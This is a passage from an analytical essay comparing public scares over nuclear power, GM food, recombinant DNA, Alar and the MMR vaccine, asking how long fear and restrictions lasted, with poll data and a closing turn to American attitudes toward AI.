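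The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was far worse than the accident at Three Mile Island. In June, 73 per cent of Americans told Gallup they were against a local plant. Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* describes opinion on building more plants as ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl, with almost no change afterwards. In March 1999, 60 per cent of Americans opposed new plants and 26 per cent favoured them. The majority against nuclear power had held for 13 years, which easily meets the one-year test for a lasting change.

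However, Chernobyl did not make everyone more afraid for themselves. *Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions* found that, among the personal harms people expected from a nuclear accident, only cancer and genetic damage changed significantly, and people expected both less. People could also oppose new plants and still accept existing ones. In 1994, 57 per cent of Americans favoured using nuclear energy, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*.

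### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists how many reactors utilities and government agencies ordered and cancelled each year. These figures can be used to test the popular account that Three Mile Island killed the American nuclear industry. If it had, orders should have collapsed after March 1979.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations |
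|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 |

Reactor orders fell by 90 per cent between 1973 and 1975. In the four years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. Cancellations then rose modestly, from an average of 9.2 a year in 1974–78 to 10.8 a year in 1979–83. The accident can't have caused the collapse in orders, which came first, but it may have helped to prevent a recovery.

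Slower growth in demand explains much of the collapse. For decades American electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it roughly every ten years, and utilities ordered power stations on the assumption that this would continue. After the oil crisis of 1973, prices rose and the economy slowed. The Energy Information Administration's figures for nuclear output, divided by the nuclear share of all electricity, give the total that the country generated:

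1973: 83.5 / 0.045 ≈ 1,860 billion kilowatt-hours

1983: 293.7 / 0.127 ≈ 2,310 billion kilowatt-hours

That is growth of 2.2 per cent a year. If growth had been 7 per cent, the total in 1983 would have been about 3,660 billion kilowatt-hours. A one-gigawatt reactor running at that year's average of 54 per cent of capacity produced about 4.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so the difference equals the output of about 280 reactors, more than the 259 that Americans had ordered since 1953. Coal would have met much of the extra demand, but many of the reactors on order were no longer needed.

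Reactors also cost much more than their buyers expected. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that plants begun in 1966 and 1967 had cost about twice the original estimates, and plants begun in 1974 and 1975 nearly four times. High interest rates made every year of delay more costly.

Fear may still have contributed, because opposition can raise costs. Campaigners fought projects in licensing hearings and in court, and a 1971 ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced the regulator to review environmental effects in full. Regulators also ordered design changes to half-built plants. Some of those changes dealt with real faults, such as those exposed by a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Utilities also managed many projects badly, so it's hard to say how much of the extra cost came from public pressure. But that pressure had been building for years, so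 any effect on orders before 1979 came from a long campaign rather than a sudden scare.

Three Mile Island changed the rules for plants already under construction. The regulator issued no full-power operating licences in 1979 and only two in 1980. It then required emergency plans for the area around each plant, which gave local governments something close to a veto. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, declared that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the nearly finished Shoreham plant and refused to take part in planning. The plant, which cost more than $5 billion, received its full-power licence in April 1989, shut down two months later and never restarted.

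The backlash made new projects very difficult, but it closed few existing reactors, and most plants close to completion opened. Five days after Chernobyl, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that a trade group expected 18 more reactors by 1990. From 1987 to 1990 alone, 16 received full-power licences. American nuclear output more than doubled between 1978 and 1990.

### Countries that gave up nuclear power and countries that kept it

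News of the accidents reached every country with reactors, but governments responded in very different ways.

| Country | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Voters rejected the Zwentendorf plant in November 1978 | The finished plant never opened |
| Sweden | After a referendum in 1980, parliament set 2010 as the date for closing all reactors | Parliament dropped the plan, and six reactors still run |
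| Italy | Voters turned against nuclear power in referendums in 1987 | The last reactors closed in 1990 |
| Germany | A law of 2002 began a phase-out, and the government sped it up in 2011 | The last three reactors closed in April 2023 |
| France | The state began a huge building programme in 1974 and kept to it after both accidents | Reactors supply about two thirds of electricity |

Political institutions explain these differences better than Slovic's dimensions do, since the technology was much the same everywhere. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and argued in 1986 that their success depended on how open each state was to outsiders and how well it could carry out its own plans. France had a state-owned electricity company and ministries that protesters could hardly influence. It also had little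 oil or gas of its own. In West Germany, opponents could delay projects through the courts and state governments. Proportional representation let the Green party, founded in 1980, enter the federal parliament in 1983 with under 6 per cent of the vote. The Greens were in government when Germany passed its phase-out law.

Chance mattered too. Austrians rejected the Zwentendorf plant by about 30,000 votes, four months before Three Mile Island. If about 15,000 had voted the other way, the plant would probably have been running when the accident happened, and Austria would have had to decide whether to close it.

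Fear can also fade near the site of a disaster. *On 40th Anniversary of Chernobyl Disaster* (Goble, 2026) reports surveys by the Russian pollster VTsIOM in which support for building and using nuclear power plants rose from 14 per cent of Russians in 1990 to 78 per cent in 2026. VTsIOM is state-owned, and respondents may have been less frank in wartime than in 1990, but those problems are unlikely to explain a rise of 64 points.

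### The recovery of support, and what remained

American opinion has also recovered, though not steadily. Reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down in March 2011 after a tsunami. The following month, ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) reported that 64 per cent of Americans opposed building more plants, up from 53 per cent in 2008. In Gallup's polls, support for using nuclear energy reached 62 per cent in 2010, fell to 44 per cent by 2016 and was back at 61 per cent in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reported that about six in ten Americans support building more plants, up from 43 per cent in 2020.

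Gallup links the 2016 low in support for nuclear power to cheap fuel and the later recovery to inflation. Technology companies have also promised to expand nuclear power to run their data centres. This suggests that the price of the alternatives now matters at least as much as memories of accidents, though it doesn't prove what changed people's minds.

Opposition to nuclear power is strongest when the plant would be nearby. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that a record 46 per cent of Americans want more emphasis on nuclear power, yet 53 per cent would oppose a plant in their own area, ten points fewer than in 2001. More Americans, seven in ten, would oppose a local AI data centre. Nuclear power divides the parties less than other energy sources do, but Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that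 only 38 per cent of Democrats wanted the government to encourage it, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans.

Legal restrictions have changed more slowly than public opinion. When Gallup found 55 per cent support in 2023, twelve states still restricted new plants, according to Grist's *US Support for Nuclear Power Soars*. California passed its restriction in 1976, before either accident. The law bars new reactors until the federal government approves a way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. Nearly fifty years later no such site existed, so the law remained in force. Some states have reversed course, including West Virginia, which repealed its ban.

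The nuclear industry also lost suppliers and experienced engineers during the decades without orders, and a change in public opinion can't quickly restore them. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, were seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Lack of practice was only one of the reasons, but it made such projects riskier for the next buyer. These losses began with the collapse in orders, so fear was only partly to blame.

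### Europe's rejection of GM food

Europe's scare over GM food followed one about beef. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s. Ministers insisted that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger on camera. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new fatal brain disease in humans, which went on to kill 178 people in Britain. Although BSE has nothing to do with genetic engineering, European shoppers learned from it that official assurances about food could be wrong.

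British shoppers accepted GM food at first. In February 1996, a month before the announcement, two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The cans were clearly labelled, cost less than the ordinary kind and sold well. That autumn the first GM soybeans arrived from the United States, where exporters had mixed them with conventional beans. A large share of processed foods contained soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid the new beans. In Slovic's terms, the risk had become involuntary, and the benefits went to farmers and seed companies.

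In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats had grown poorly and had weakened immune systems after eating GM potatoes. The potatoes, which were not on sale as food, carried a snowdrop gene for a protein that harms insects. The institute suspended Pusztai within days and did not renew his contract. Press coverage peaked in February 1999, when more than 20 scientists publicly defended him. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work that June and judged it too flawed to support any conclusion. By then the story was also about the institute, which appeared to have something to hide because it had silenced its own scientist.

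Supermarkets acted against GM food before governments did. Iceland, a frozen food chain, announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and Tesco followed in 1999, as did the British branches of Unilever and Nestlé. No law required this, and retailers did not need to believe that the food was dangerous. Suppose that avoiding GM soya adds 0.1 per cent to a supermarket's costs, but keeping it would drive 2 per cent of customers to a rival. The supermarket will avoid GM soya even if the other 98 per cent don't care. A retailer's decision can turn a minority's worry into a restriction for everyone, particularly when the product has no benefit that shoppers would miss.

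Governments then stopped approving new crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the European Union (EU) had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. National governments had 87 weighted votes between them, and a decision needed 62, so any group with 26 could prevent one. The five countries had

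3 + 10 + 5 + 10 + 2 = 30 votes,

although only about a third of the EU's population lived in them. Formally, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve a crop itself if ministers failed to decide, as it had done with a GM maize in 1997. It chose not to force the issue. The EU approved no new GM crop from October 1998 to May 2004. This was a moratorium in practice, though no law ever declared one.

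The labelling rules took effect in April 2004. They require a label on any food in which more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient comes from GM sources, even if the ingredient is a refined oil with no detectable trace of the modified gene. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed need no label, and Europe has continued to import very large quantities of GM soya for its livestock. The rules removed the stated reason for the moratorium but did little to bring GM food back, since worried shoppers could use the labels to avoid it.

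Unlike American opposition to reactors, European worry about GM food hardly faded in its first decade. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, found that support for GM food fell in most member states between 1996 and 1999 and had partly recovered by 2002. In 2005, 62 per cent of Europeans said they were worried about GM ingredients, and 66 per cent said so in 2010, twelve years after Pusztai's broadcast. In another Eurobarometer survey that year, 61 per cent disagreed that GM food development should be encouraged and 23 per cent agreed.

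In 2019, when respondents could choose up to five concerns from a list, only 27 per cent picked GM ingredients. Antibiotic and hormone residues in meat came first, with 44 per cent. The figures suggest that GM food had become a low priority, but because of the five-choice limit they don't show that worry had more than halved.

### Why the United States went another way

American farmers began planting GM soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996, and by 2000 more than half of the country's soybeans were GM. By the time most consumers had heard of the technology, farmers already had a strong interest in keeping it. The Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 that GM foods needed no special label if they were otherwise like ordinary ones, so shoppers had no label to look for and retailers had little reason to compete over GM-free food. Federal agencies made the decisions, so a small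 group of governments could not block approvals as five did in Europe.

Americans also trusted their food regulators more, having had no BSE crisis. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that nations fear different risks partly because different examples come to mind, and that cascades within each country then widen the gap. This explanation fits the case well, but perhaps too easily, since an analyst can nearly always find a memorable example afterwards. The United States could have had a similar cascade in 2000, when campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animals, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products and exports suffered, but no general backlash followed.

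In 2018, 49 per cent of Americans told Pew Research Center that GM food was worse for health than other food. Congress eventually required disclosure, and since 2022 companies have had to identify "bioengineered" ingredients in many products. Many Americans thus share the European belief but don't face Europe's restrictions. The United States and Europe differ more in what their governments, farmers and retailers did while the technology was still new.

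### Europe's rules after the alarm

The moratorium ended in 2004, but many of the rules and institutions that developed around it remained. The European Food Safety Authority, which the EU created in 2002 after BSE and other food scandals, still assesses every GM application. A 2015 law lets national governments ban the cultivation of GM crops that the EU has approved, and 17 of the 28 members at the time used it to do so throughout their territory. EU farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Germany has an official "GM-free" label that covers milk and meat from animals raised without GM feed, so some producers now have a commercial reason to support keeping the distinction. The German chemical group BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

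The EU has now loosened the rules for newer methods. Its main GM legislation dates from 2001, before tools such as CRISPR allowed breeders to edit a plant's own genes precisely. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that this legislation covered edited plants. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation on new genomic techniques, its term for these methods. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, the regulation divides such plants into two categories. It treats plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced like ordinary plants, once officials have verified this. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the existing GM rules, which require a risk assessment and an authorisation before sale.

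The law's exceptions reflect the old worries. At the European Parliament's request, the first category excludes plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, the traits of the GM crops that caused the original dispute. Organic farmers may not use any of the new plants, although EUbusiness notes that unavoidable traces of the first category will not count as a breach. The law also has safeguards on patents and, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026), protects farmers' right to save and replant seed. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no comparable route.

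Supporters and opponents of the regulation both remain organised. A coalition of 30 food and farming organisations welcomed it, according to *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology. The article describes the regulation as the result of more than eight years of negotiation. Opponents accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders, according to EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026).

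The restrictions did not weaken over those eight years as GM food fell down the list of people's concerns, which suggests that public fear alone did not sustain them. A rule stays in force even if nobody thinks about it, and to change these rules, reformers had to win over the Commission, Parliament and enough national governments, while opponents needed to hold only one of the three. The reform did not ease the rules for crops made by the older method of inserting genes from other species. The European Commission says that the new rules for edited plants will apply only from 17 July 2028, almost thirty years after Pusztai's broadcast.

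## Scares that faded: recombinant DNA, Alar and the MMR vaccine

Genetic engineering had already caused a scare a quarter of a century before European supermarkets dropped GM ingredients. The scientists doing the work started it, and most of the alarm was gone within about five years. A 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that some American growers sprayed on apples, passed even faster, but growers never went back to using it. By contrast, the British government never restricted the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, but vaccination rates took about fifteen years to recover from the scare over it.

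### Recombinant DNA: insiders warn about their own work

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in both laboratories and the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg postponed further experiments because he could not be sure his staff were safe.

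By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* and shown that it worked there. Alarmed colleagues took the matter to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice. On 26 July 1974 he and his committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop some of this research until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that the pause covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

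No major AI laboratory stopped work after the 2023 pause letter, but Berg had an easier task. He was addressing a small field of mostly academic researchers, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of their work, could stop funding anyone who refused. No company was yet selling a product made with the technique, and his moratorium had a definite end.

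The pause in recombinant DNA research ended in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 participants met there for four days, with 16 journalists watching. Most participants agreed that research should resume under strict rules, which the NIH issued in the summer of 1976. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more precautions. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks and showers on the way out. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At the level called EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

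The rules did not reassure everyone in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". The hearing he called on 23 June 1976 began with high school students singing "This Land Is Your Land", according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In early July Berg (1976) wrote to the mayor and the city council, introducing himself as one of the first scientists to express concern and predicting far-reaching benefits. The council still imposed a three-month moratorium and later extended it for three more months.

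Cambridge also appointed a board of local citizens, who listened to both sides for months and recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The city turned their advice into an ordinance in February 1977, so the National Library of Medicine is wrong to state that no federal, state or local proposal became law. It is right about Congress, where members introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and none passed. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the field, but scientists lobbied hard against the bills and he withdrew his support that autumn. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in December 1978 and within a few years had exempted most routine experiments or moved them to the lowest levels of containment.

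### Why the alarm over gene-splicing fell

The simplest reason the fear of recombinant DNA faded is that no accident happened. If each experiment has a probability p of causing an accident, the probability of n experiments without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 experiments without an accident, one can be 95 per cent confident that the risk in each is below about 3 in 10,000. Specialists in infectious disease had also concluded at a workshop in June 1977 that nobody could turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ.

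This kind of reassurance depends on later experiments resembling earlier ones. It would be much weaker for AI, because people who fear extinction are worried about systems more capable than any that exist, and the safety of many chatbots is little evidence that a machine able to outwit its makers would be safe.

The rules probably helped too. The National Library of Medicine says scientists' caution did much to calm the public, though its account is sympathetic to Berg. The guidelines let worried politicians support the research without seeming careless, and the NIH could loosen them without a vote in Congress as evidence came in. It's hard to separate the effect of the rules from that of experience, because the research also went without accidents in those years.

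Useful products came too late to have started the decline. Researchers made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, but American regulators didn't approve it for diabetics until 1982, years after the bills had failed. The prospect of such medicines may have influenced politicians earlier. Once insulin was on sale, anyone who wanted to ban the technique also had to explain what patients would do without the drug.

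Another reason is that the public had learned of the danger from scientists. There was no accident or illness to point to, so when most of the experts changed their minds, the remaining critics had little else to support their case. By 1986 the issue drew less attention and few people were campaigning about it, but it was less clear that their worries had faded. In a Harris survey for Congress that year, 66 per cent of Americans expected genetic engineering to make life better, while 52 per cent thought its products were at least somewhat likely to endanger people or the environment.

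### Alar: the fear passed and the ban stayed

Alar was a brand name for daminozide, a growth regulator made by the chemical company Uniroyal. It kept apples on the tree longer, which gave growers more time to pick them and made the fruit redder and firmer. It also breaks down into UDMH, which had caused tumours in mice. On 1 February 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that growers could keep using it on apples for about another 18 months. Critics called this an extension, while defenders of Alar called it a phase-out.

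On 26 February the CBS programme *60 Minutes* called Alar the "most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply". The presenter spoke in front of a giant apple marked with a skull and crossbones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alar Panic Shows Power of Media to Trigger Fear* (1994). About 40 million people watched. The programme relied on a study of pesticides and children by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group whose public relations firm had negotiated an exclusive deal with the producers.

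Estimates of the drop in apple sales vary. In May 1989 the head of a growers' association said that apple sales were down 20 per cent and sales of apple sauce and juice were down 30 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). He put the losses at $50 million so far and expected another $50 million. NRDC's *All About Alar* cites estimates that purchases fell by as much as 60 per cent that spring. Both could be right if the larger figure describes the worst weeks, but neither source gives weekly figures. Sales stayed below normal until late in the year and then reached a record in 1990, according to HuffPost.

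Most of the growers who lost money had not used Alar. The industry said at the time that only 5 per cent of growers did (Holmes, 1989). If those growers produced 5 per cent of the apples, sales would have fallen by at most 5 per cent had shoppers refused only treated fruit. Sales fell by 20 per cent, so at least three quarters of the lost sales would have been of untreated fruit. Shoppers could not tell treated apples from untreated ones, so they avoided both.

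This gave growers a strong reason to stop using Alar even if they thought it harmless, and by May they had promised to do so. Uniroyal took it off the American market that year, still insisting that it was safe, and the EPA ended its use on food in November. Shoppers then had no Alar left to avoid, and they lost very little because they could still buy apples.

The two sides still disagree about whether Alar was dangerous. The American Council on Science and Health's *An Unhappy Anniversary* argues that the mice received doses equivalent to drinking 19,000 quarts of juice a day for life. The high doses were meant to make a small risk detectable. The EPA's estimate, reported in HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, was 45 extra cancers per million people exposed for a lifetime, or about one in 22,000. Researchers would have needed some 22,000 mice to find a single extra tumour at ordinary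 doses, so they gave high doses to a few dozen and assumed that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. The Council's stronger objection is that 80 per cent of the male mice died early of poisoning. Tumours in animals that sick may be poor evidence of the risk to people eating apples.

If the EPA's figure of 45 in a million was correct, Alar would cause about 11,000 cancers over a lifetime among 250 million Americans. The agency regarded any risk above one in a million as more than negligible, so it had grounds for ending the use of a chemical that mainly improved the look and handling of fruit. But even at that figure, Alar would add less than 0.005 percentage points to one person's lifetime cancer risk of more than a third, so the broadcast made the danger to an individual family seem far greater than it was.

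The press later came to see Alar as a false alarm. Meadows, an environmental scientist who disputed this, cites a count of 160 references to Alar in 80 articles from 1995, nearly all of which treated the scare as unfounded. Growers sued CBS and lost, but about a dozen states passed laws that make it easier to sue people who disparage food. Alar did not come back, but the scare did not end the use of other pesticides on apples. Two decades after the scare, the Department of Agriculture found pesticide residues on 98 per cent of the apples it tested, all within federal limits, according to ABC7 New York's *Chemicals coat apples decades after Alar scare*.

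### MMR: a refuted scare that lasted

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in The Lancet about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, most of them autism. The parents or doctors of several of the children linked the onset of symptoms to the MMR vaccine. The researchers did not claim in the paper to have proved a connection, but at a press conference Wakefield recommended giving the three vaccines separately.

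English children are due their first MMR dose at about 13 months, and officials count how many have had it by their second birthday, so a change in parents' behaviour takes up to a year to appear in the figures. The table uses figures from the NHS Information Centre's *NHS Immunisation Statistics England 2010-11* (2011).

| Year of second birthday | Vaccinated | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | 91.5% | |
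| 1997–98 | 90.8% | Wakefield's paper |
| 1998–99 | 88.3% | |
| 1999–2000 | 87.6% | Study of 498 autistic children in London finds no link |
| 2000–01 | 87.4% | |
| 2001–02 | 84.1% | Newspapers ask whether the prime minister's baby has had the vaccine |
| 2002–03 | 81.8% | Study of 537,000 Danish children finds no link |
| 2003–04 | 79.9% | Ten of the authors withdraw the paper's interpretation |
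| 2004–05 | 80.9% | |
| 2005–06 | 84.1% | |
| 2006–07 | 85.2% | |
| 2007–08 | 84.6% | |
| 2008–09 | 84.9% | National catch-up campaign |
| 2009–10 | 88.2% | The Lancet retracts the paper |
| 2010–11 | 89.1% | |

The scare grew after the paper appeared. Coverage fell by 10.9 percentage points between 1997–98 and 2003–04, and 7.5 of those points were lost after 2000–01, when the claim was three years old and researchers had already published evidence against it. Coverage kept falling after the Danish study, which was tens of thousands of times larger than Wakefield's. Parents were hearing about MMR from newspapers and from each other, and probably few of them compared the sizes of the studies.

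Parents' fear was largely limited to MMR. Throughout the worst years, 93 to 94 per cent of two-year-olds had their other routine vaccines, according to the NHS Information Centre's *NHS Immunisation Statistics England 2007-08*. Some parents paid for separate measles and rubella vaccines, which the official figures don't include. Others only delayed MMR, and coverage by the age of five fell no lower than about 85 per cent, according to the UK government's *Ready reckoner background document*. If coverage had stayed at its 1996–97 level, about half a million more children would have had the vaccine by their second birthday over the period in the table, assuming roughly 600,000 children in each year.

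In *Vaccination coverage for children and mothers* (2025), the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, attributes the recovery to the retractions. The partial retraction of March 2004 fits the timing, but so does an investigation published a few weeks earlier, which revealed that lawyers preparing a case against vaccine makers had paid Wakefield. The full retraction came too late to explain much, because the Lancet issued it in February 2010, and by the end of that March coverage had already regained 8.3 of the 11.6 percentage points lost since 1996–97. Coverage did not pass its old level until 2012–13, when it reached 92 per cent. The next year it was nearly 93 per cent, the highest since the vaccine was introduced in 1988, according to Nursery World's *Number of children having MMR vaccine continues to rise*.

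A scare can have its worst effects after the public has stopped worrying. By the time worry about the MMR vaccine had faded, children who had missed it were teenagers. In 2012 and 2013 measles infected about 1,200 people in and around Swansea, in Wales, many of them of secondary school age.

Coverage has since fallen again. The Health Protection Report's *Vaccination coverage statistics for children aged up to 5 years, England* (2026) puts it at 87.9 per cent for 2025–26, the lowest since 2008–09. In January 2026 the World Health Organization announced that Britain had lost its measles elimination status, after 2,911 confirmed cases in England in 2024 (LSHTM, *Rapid Reaction*, 2026).

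The more recent fall in MMR coverage appears to be mostly due to causes other than Wakefield. Since its peak in the past decade, MMR coverage at age two has fallen by 3.7 percentage points, while coverage of the six-in-one vaccine, which he never criticised, has fallen by 2.8. About three quarters of the decline is therefore common to both, whereas in 2003 coverage of the other vaccines hardly changed. Doctors and local councils cite poverty and the difficulty of getting appointments as well as hesitancy, according to iHV's *UK loses measles elimination status* (2026).

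The fear has revived most clearly in the United States. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who spent years promoting the supposed link between vaccines and autism, became health secretary in 2025. That November, 27 years after the MMR paper was published and 15 years after it was retracted, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. The paper's central idea then had more official support than it ever had in Britain. Experts quoted in Live Science's *The UK has lost its measles elimination status* name Kennedy among those contributing to falling vaccination and rising measles.

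### Five scares compared

The next table sets these three cases beside nuclear power and GM food.

| | Nuclear power, US | GM food, Europe | Recombinant DNA, US | Alar, US | MMR, England |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Long campaign, then accidents in 1979 and 1986 | Unlabelled imports in 1996, broadcast in 1998 | Scientists' letter, 1974 | Broadcast, 1989 | Medical paper, 1998 |
| Visible victims | None at Three Mile Island, many at Chernobyl | None | None | None | Autistic children, though the vaccine was not the cause |
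| Personal stake | High near plants | Daily food | Low outside laboratories | Children's food | One's own child |
| Substitutes | Coal and gas | Ordinary crops | Few for researchers | Apples without Alar | Separate vaccines, or waiting |
| Organised opponents | Many, for decades | Many, for decades | Some scientists and local politicians | NRDC and allies | Parents' groups and lawyers |
| Legal veto points | Licensing, courts, states | National governments | City councils, NIH | EPA | None over the programme; any parent could refuse |
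| Duration of fear | At least 13 years after Chernobyl | At least 12 years | About 5 years | Under a year | About 15 years, with later revivals |
| Duration of restriction | Some state bans since 1976 | Since 1998, now easing | Moratorium of 7 months; strict rules for a few years, light ones since | Permanent | None |

Restrictions lasted where organised opponents could persuade someone with the power to stop the technology, and where most people would miss little without it. Europeans had ordinary soya, Americans had coal, and apple growers managed without Alar. The NIH could have stopped recombinant DNA research, but it funded the work and wanted it to continue. No British authority wanted to withdraw MMR.

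Fear lasted longest where people had a personal stake and had to keep making the decision, as each new set of parents did with MMR. Alar also involved children, but the fear ended after it was withdrawn because parents no longer had a decision to make. This suggests that a restriction can shorten a scare. Visible victims seem to matter less than one might expect, since fear of GM food lasted without any.

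### Why five famous cases can't prove a rule

With so few cases, patterns like these arise easily by chance. Suppose that each of the table's six possible causes were a yes-or-no feature decided by tossing a coin. Five cases give 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, and two of them, the pattern of outcomes and its exact opposite, would look like a perfect explanation. The chance that at least one of six meaningless features fits perfectly is

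1 − (15/16)⁶ ≈ 0.32.

The real odds are worse, because the person filling in such a table already knows how each story ended, and that can influence how they classify ambiguous cases. For example, "some scientists and local politicians" could be counted as organised opposition or as a lack of it.

The cases are also famous, and scares that changed something are more likely to become famous. If 10 out of 100 scares led to lasting restrictions, and historians remembered eight of those but only nine of the other 90, then 8 of the 17 remembered scares would have led to lasting restrictions. That is 47 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all scares.

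Longer lists reduce this problem but don't remove it. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews Allan Mazur's study of 31 American controversies over health and technology from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had listed. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings that sources or journalists had hyped were as likely to be valid as the rest, so sensational presentation is not evidence that a warning is true or false. But all 31 had become public controversies, and Mazur studied whether the warnings were true, not how long their effects lasted.

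Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They agreed with the critics on only four, including the warning label the United States required on the sweetener saccharin from 1977. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. MMR did not count because no government had restricted it. Their standard favours regulators, since a case qualified only if scientists had become highly confident there was no danger. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that officials often ban harmless things because the public is frightened.

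*Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is the list closest to the subject of backlash. It covers technologies that somebody had a large incentive to develop but did not. AI Impacts had investigated three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. It listed another eleven, including GM crops, as only plausible examples. Mass fear was important for nuclear power, but geoengineering was held back mainly by scientists and small campaign groups, and the trials were restricted by ethics committees. This is consistent with the importance of veto points in the five cases, and suggests that a technology can face lasting restrictions without a scare.

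In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts adds that opponents still cite accidents decades later and that regulators get more blame for a bad approval than credit for a good one. It doubts that the lessons carry over fully to AI, because inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine.

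The list contains only technologies that people resisted. To learn how often scares lead to lasting restrictions, a researcher would have to start with every warning published in some past year, including the forgotten ones, and follow each for decades, but none of these three lists was compiled that way.

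## What people who oppose AI say they object to

Extinction is one of the reasons Americans gave in 2026 for disliking AI, but usually not the main one. They also expect AI to destroy jobs, think other people will misuse it, and distrust the companies that build it. Many object to having a data centre near their homes. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that Hinton and Coxon had little to do with the backlash, but people are often wrong about what caused their opinions. A warning about extinction could make someone angrier about an electricity bill even if they never mention the warning in an interview.

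### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked Americans whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in their country over the next 20 years. Seventy-one per cent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in August 2024, while the share expecting more stayed at 5 per cent. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 63 to 73 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. Pew's survey of 37 countries also found widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality, according to *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026).

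Pew asked people to predict what would happen in the whole country, which is not quite the same as asking what they object to. Someone can expect fewer jobs but feel safe in their own, or even look forward to working less.

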